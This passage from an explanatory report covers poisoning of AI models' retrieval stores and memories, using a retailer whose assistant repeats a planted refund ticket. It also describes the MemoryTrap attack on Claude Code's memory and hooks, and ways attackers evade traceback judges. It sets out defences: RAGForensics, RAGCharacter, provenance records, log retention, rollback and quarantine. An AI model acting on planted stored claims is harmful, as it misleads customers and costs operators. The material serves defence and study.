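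The retailer could similarly keep its refund period in a protected table and compare it with any period mentioned in a new ticket. The false ticket would fail this check on its first night, before any customer could retrieve it. The retailer could also check the assistant's answers. An answer that promises a refund after five months conflicts with the 30-day rule, whether the false claim came from one passage, from five, or from two that seemed harmless separately.

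This works only for facts that have an official record. Refund periods, prices and patient numbers do, but advice on fixing a kettle that switches itself off usually does not. Support tickets are often useful because they contain knowledge that nobody has written down elsewhere, so the retailer has nothing to check that knowledge against.

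## Tracing and removing poison after it has acted

When a fact has no official record, the retailer may learn that a ticket was false only after the assistant has repeated its claim to a customer. That wrong answer can be the first strong evidence of the attack, and it gives the analyst a question, a date and the false claim. If a stored document caused the answer, it was among the five passages the assistant retrieved, so the analyst can check those instead of searching 1.2 million documents. Any passage that supports the false claim is suspect, so the analyst no longer has to guess what poison looks like.

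However, users don't report every wrong answer. The customer with the five-month-old kettle got a better deal than the policy allows and had no reason to complain. The finance team noticed seven weeks later, and only because late refunds were adding up.

### From a wrong answer to its writer

An investigation that starts from a late refund needs a different record at each step.

| Step | What the retailer must have kept | Result in the refund case |
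|---|---|---|
| Find the answer | Conversations linked to refunds | The promise of 14 April |
| Find the passages behind it | Retrieval log with document identifiers | Five passages, including the false ticket |
| Find the passage responsible | The passages as they read that day | The ticket that allows refunds for a year |
| Find the writer | Provenance for the ticket | A customer account, 3 March |
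| Find the writer's other additions | An index of documents by author and source | Any other tickets from that account |
| Find other affected answers | A retrieval log searchable by document | Every conversation that retrieved the ticket |

Without a retrieval log, the retailer can ask the question again and see what the system retrieves now. But about 163,000 documents arrived between the bad answer and 2 June, and some may outrank the ticket. On a public wiki, someone may have deleted the false sentence by then.

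The last step matters because poison can spread through honest users. If staff close the kettle conversation as resolved and the import job adds it to the store, a second document will suggest that a five-month-old kettle qualifies for a refund. Searching for documents from the attacker's account would miss this one because an innocent customer wrote it, but searching for conversations that used the first ticket would find it. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against AI agents, describes a similar case in which false refund policies in a shared memory mislead other agents. It recommends keeping a history of how stored knowledge developed so that investigators can follow such a chain.

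### Finding the passage responsible

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a system for investigations that begin when a user reports a wrong answer. The system retrieves the top-k passages for the reported question. A language model then receives the question, the wrong answer and one passage at a time, and judges whether the passage pushes towards that answer. RAGForensics removes the passages it flags, retrieves again, and stops when it has k passages that the model considers harmless.

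The judge has instructions to ignore whether the answer is true, so unlike a content filter, it doesn't need the retailer's refund policy.

The tests covered two versions of PoisonedRAG and an attack that plants instructions, on three document collections, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged 0.4% to 2.7% of the clean ones. A method that needs less computation, asking the answering model which passages it had used, missed 17% to 33% of PoisonedRAG's texts. When attackers adapted their poison to mislead the judge, RAGForensics missed at most 4.7% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged at most 4.3% of the clean ones.

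These tests used at least five poisoned texts per question, so they do not show how well the system traces a single one. The ratio of false positives to real finds would also be higher in ordinary use. If the judge examines five clean passages per complaint and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one passage in 2% to 13% of complaints. With 1,000 complaints a month, one of them due to poison, the retailer would investigate about 20 to 130 clean cases to find the poisoned one. An analyst could manage that, because each case comes with a specific claim to check.

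An attacker could also misuse the reporting button. If they report the correct 30-day answer as wrong, the judge will probably flag the genuine returns policy, because that passage supports the reported answer. So someone has to confirm that an answer was wrong before the system removes anything.

### Finding the sentence responsible

Deleting a whole passage can also delete useful text. The false ticket might contain a good description of how to reset the kettle. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, which looks for the particular words responsible. It requires a fuller log than RAGForensics does: the retrieved passages, the exact prompt, the answer, and the position of each passage in the prompt.

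RAGCharacter hides part of the logged prompt, runs the model again and checks whether the wrong answer disappears. It first hides only the words that match the wrong answer. If that fails, it hides up to five passages, one at a time, and selects the one that weakens the wrong answer most when hidden. It then does the same with sentences and then phrases inside that passage, and finally tries to shorten the selected text. A full search takes roughly 30 model calls. If the wrong answer persists, the method keeps the first selection hidden and searches again, for up to three rounds in total. This should help when two passages make the same false claim.

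Cui and Liu tested five attacks on six models. They compared the marked text with the planted text using a character-level F1 score. The table gives the range of averages across the attacks.

| Method | F1, Natural Questions | Marked text that was not poison | F1, MS MARCO | Marked text that was not poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGCharacter | 0.86–0.98 | 0.3–13% | 0.69–0.96 | 0–23% |
| RAGForensics, whole passages | 0.03–0.14 | 93–98% | 0.10–0.34 | 76–95% |
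| RAGForensics with a step to extract the responsible text | 0.36–0.72 | 29–71% | 0.28–0.66 | 33–81% |

The second row is a poor test of RAGForensics, which was not designed to find anything smaller than a passage. The third row is fairer, although it averages only four of the six models.

All these scores cover only answers that matched a planted false answer. GPT-5-mini gave such an answer in 3% to 10% of cases, mostly because it declined to answer. In 25% to 48% of MS MARCO cases, the other five models gave answers that matched no planted text. The scores therefore do not show how often RAGCharacter would flag a clean passage as poisoned after a model makes an ordinary mistake.

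Cui and Liu also acknowledge that the method works best on attacks that state the false answer openly, and that it mainly looks for one or a few continuous pieces of text. It could miss a claim split between two passages that each seem harmless. RAGForensics might too, since its judge examines passages one at a time.

### Poisoning or an ordinary mistake

A model can give a wrong answer without an attack. To check, Zhang and colleagues remove the passages that RAGForensics has flagged and ask the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, they attribute it to the model and add a correct text to the store for the system to retrieve next time. RAGCharacter's reruns provide similar evidence, because an answer that stays the same no matter which text is hidden probably did not come from the retrieved passages.

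Either check can clear an attacker by mistake. If the system finds one of two poisoned passages, the other may still cause the wrong answer. A model can also answer the same question differently on different runs, so an analyst should repeat the test several times.

When the answer does change, the test shows that the text caused the original answer, but not that anyone planted the text. Suppose an old help article still gives a 60-day refund period from a previous policy. Removing the article would correct the answer, and both methods would probably trace the error to it. To tell that the article wasn't planted, the retailer would need to know that a staff member wrote it three years ago, when it was true.

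RAGForensics also works only for targeted attacks, which aim for a particular false answer. Some attackers just want the assistant to be wrong, and their poison may produce a different error each time, so the judge has no consistent claim to look for.

### Keeping provenance with the document

OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), compiled with more than 100 contributors, lists memory and context poisoning as entry ASI06. The threat guide recommends recording the source of every memory update, logging access to memory, and validating new entries before they become permanent. It also recommends snapshots, version control and limits on how long an agent keeps sensitive memories. The guide presents these measures as good practice and gives no measurements of how well they work.

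A provenance record for the false ticket would need to include the customer's account, the time, the ticket number and the import job that copied it. If the import job summarised several tickets into one article, the record would have to list every ticket.

An investigator who knows only which account stored an agent's memory can be misled, as with the poisoned summary buttons, so the record should also include the link or web page involved. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) recommends establishing both the user's intent and the source before storing a memory. Microsoft 365 Copilot already records memory updates in a customer's audit log. Microsoft describes full tracing, from source content to memory to later answers, as a goal.

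Provenance may lead only to a throwaway account. The retailer can still use that account to find everything else it posted and as a starting point for the methods that link accounts.

### When logs expire before the poison acts

Suppose the retailer deletes all logs after 30 days. An attacker adds a ticket on 3 March, the assistant first uses it 90 days later, on 1 June, and the customer complains the same day. The retailer can identify the ticket from the retrieval log. But the log entry for the write expired on 2 April, so the retailer can't tell who filed the ticket unless the ticket carries its own provenance record.

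More generally, let D be the number of days between the write and the wrong answer, and R the number between the answer and the investigation. Logs kept for L days identify the retrieved passages only if

L ≥ R,

and identify the writer only if

L ≥ D + R.

In the original refund case, D is 42 and R is 49, so the retailer would need 91 days of logs to find the writer. Storing provenance with the document removes D from the calculation.

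| What the retailer keeps | Acts after 90 days, complaint the same day | Acts after 42 days, investigation 49 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Logs for 30 days | Passages but not the writer | Neither |
| Logs for 30 days, plus provenance | Both | Both, if the system still retrieves the ticket |
| Logs for 60 days, plus provenance | Both | Both |
| Logs for 180 days | Both | Both |

Keeping logs for longer increases the privacy risk. At 500,000 questions a day, 30 days of logs hold 15 million questions, and 180 days hold 90 million. Customers mention addresses, purchases and sometimes illnesses, and anyone who broke into the 180-day logs would get six times as much of this information. The retailer could delete the text after 30 days and keep only document and conversation identifiers. It could then still find which conversations had used a bad ticket, but RAGCharacter could not replay them without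 the original prompt.

Provenance needs far fewer records, about 100,000 a month compared with 15 million questions. These records are also personal data, because they link a customer to a ticket for as long as the ticket stays in the store. Deleting the ticket can destroy the evidence, so the retailer would have to keep a separate copy of the record until the investigation ends.

### Rolling back the store

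Some systems save snapshots so that an operator can restore an earlier state. OWASP's Agent Memory Guard combines snapshots with labels for the type of source, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026). Its benchmark used 40 hand-picked attack inputs, too few to show how the tool would perform in a live system.

A full rollback is poorly suited to a slow attack. Rolling the store back to 2 March would remove the one poisoned ticket, but the retailer would lose three months of additions, or about 300,000 documents. It would also need a snapshot from that date. If it kept daily snapshots for 30 days, every snapshot available on 2 June would contain the poison.

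With version histories and provenance, the retailer could instead remove only the ticket and anything derived from it. Staff could still use a snapshot from before the attack to compare how the two versions answer the same question. Neither remedy withdraws promises the assistant has already made, so the retailer still has to contact the affected customers.

Poison can also spread beyond the memory store. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes MemoryTrap, an attack that Cisco researchers demonstrated on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A developer copied a project and approved installing a software package that the agent suggested. The attack reached the agent's memory and its hooks, which are scripts that run automatically, and affected later sessions in other projects, even after a reboot. An operator who restored only the memory files would have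 left the hooks in place. After Cisco disclosed the problem, Anthropic closed the route by which memories had entered the agent's most trusted instructions.

### Holding new items in quarantine

Quarantine keeps a new document out of search results until it passes a check or a waiting period ends. A waiting period does little against a dormant attack unless someone examines the document during that time. If the retailer had held every new ticket for a week, the false refund rule would still have become searchable on 10 March, five weeks before anyone asked about the kettle.

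At about 3,300 new documents a day, a one-week quarantine keeps roughly the newest 23,000 documents out of retrieval at any time. These would include the fix for a fault that appeared yesterday, and customers need such a fix most in the first few days.

The retailer could quarantine only the documents that could do the most damage. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, describes a similar proposal by the security company Forcepoint. An assistant would store each memory with its source and a risk score, and give extra weight to payment details and security contacts. If a new memory contradicted an existing one, the assistant would hold the new one until the user confirmed it.

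For the retailer, this could mean holding the 33 or so new documents on returns each day until a staff member has read them. Most would be available within a day, and documents on other subjects would not be delayed. But the reviewer would need to compare each ticket with the policy. The staff member who closed the false ticket had already seen it, but was presumably dealing with a customer rather than checking a rule.

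### Demonstrations and real attempts

TechRadar describes a hypothetical example of long-lived poisoning from Forcepoint. Hidden text on a web page names a false emergency travel agent. An assistant stores the claim and recommends the agent a month later, after the user's flight is cancelled. O'Flaherty reported the same warning from Forcepoint in November 2026. TechRadar adds that researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. MemoryTrap was also a demonstration.

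The strongest evidence from real use is still the set of promotional prompts that Microsoft found in email traffic. All of them came from real businesses, some in health and finance, and Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools that marketers use to add buttons with such prompts to websites. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many assistants stored the instruction or changed a later recommendation, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

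No public report appears to have traced a real user's loss to a record that an attacker planted weeks before. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because an operator with 30 days of logs and no provenance records would have little chance of tracing one.
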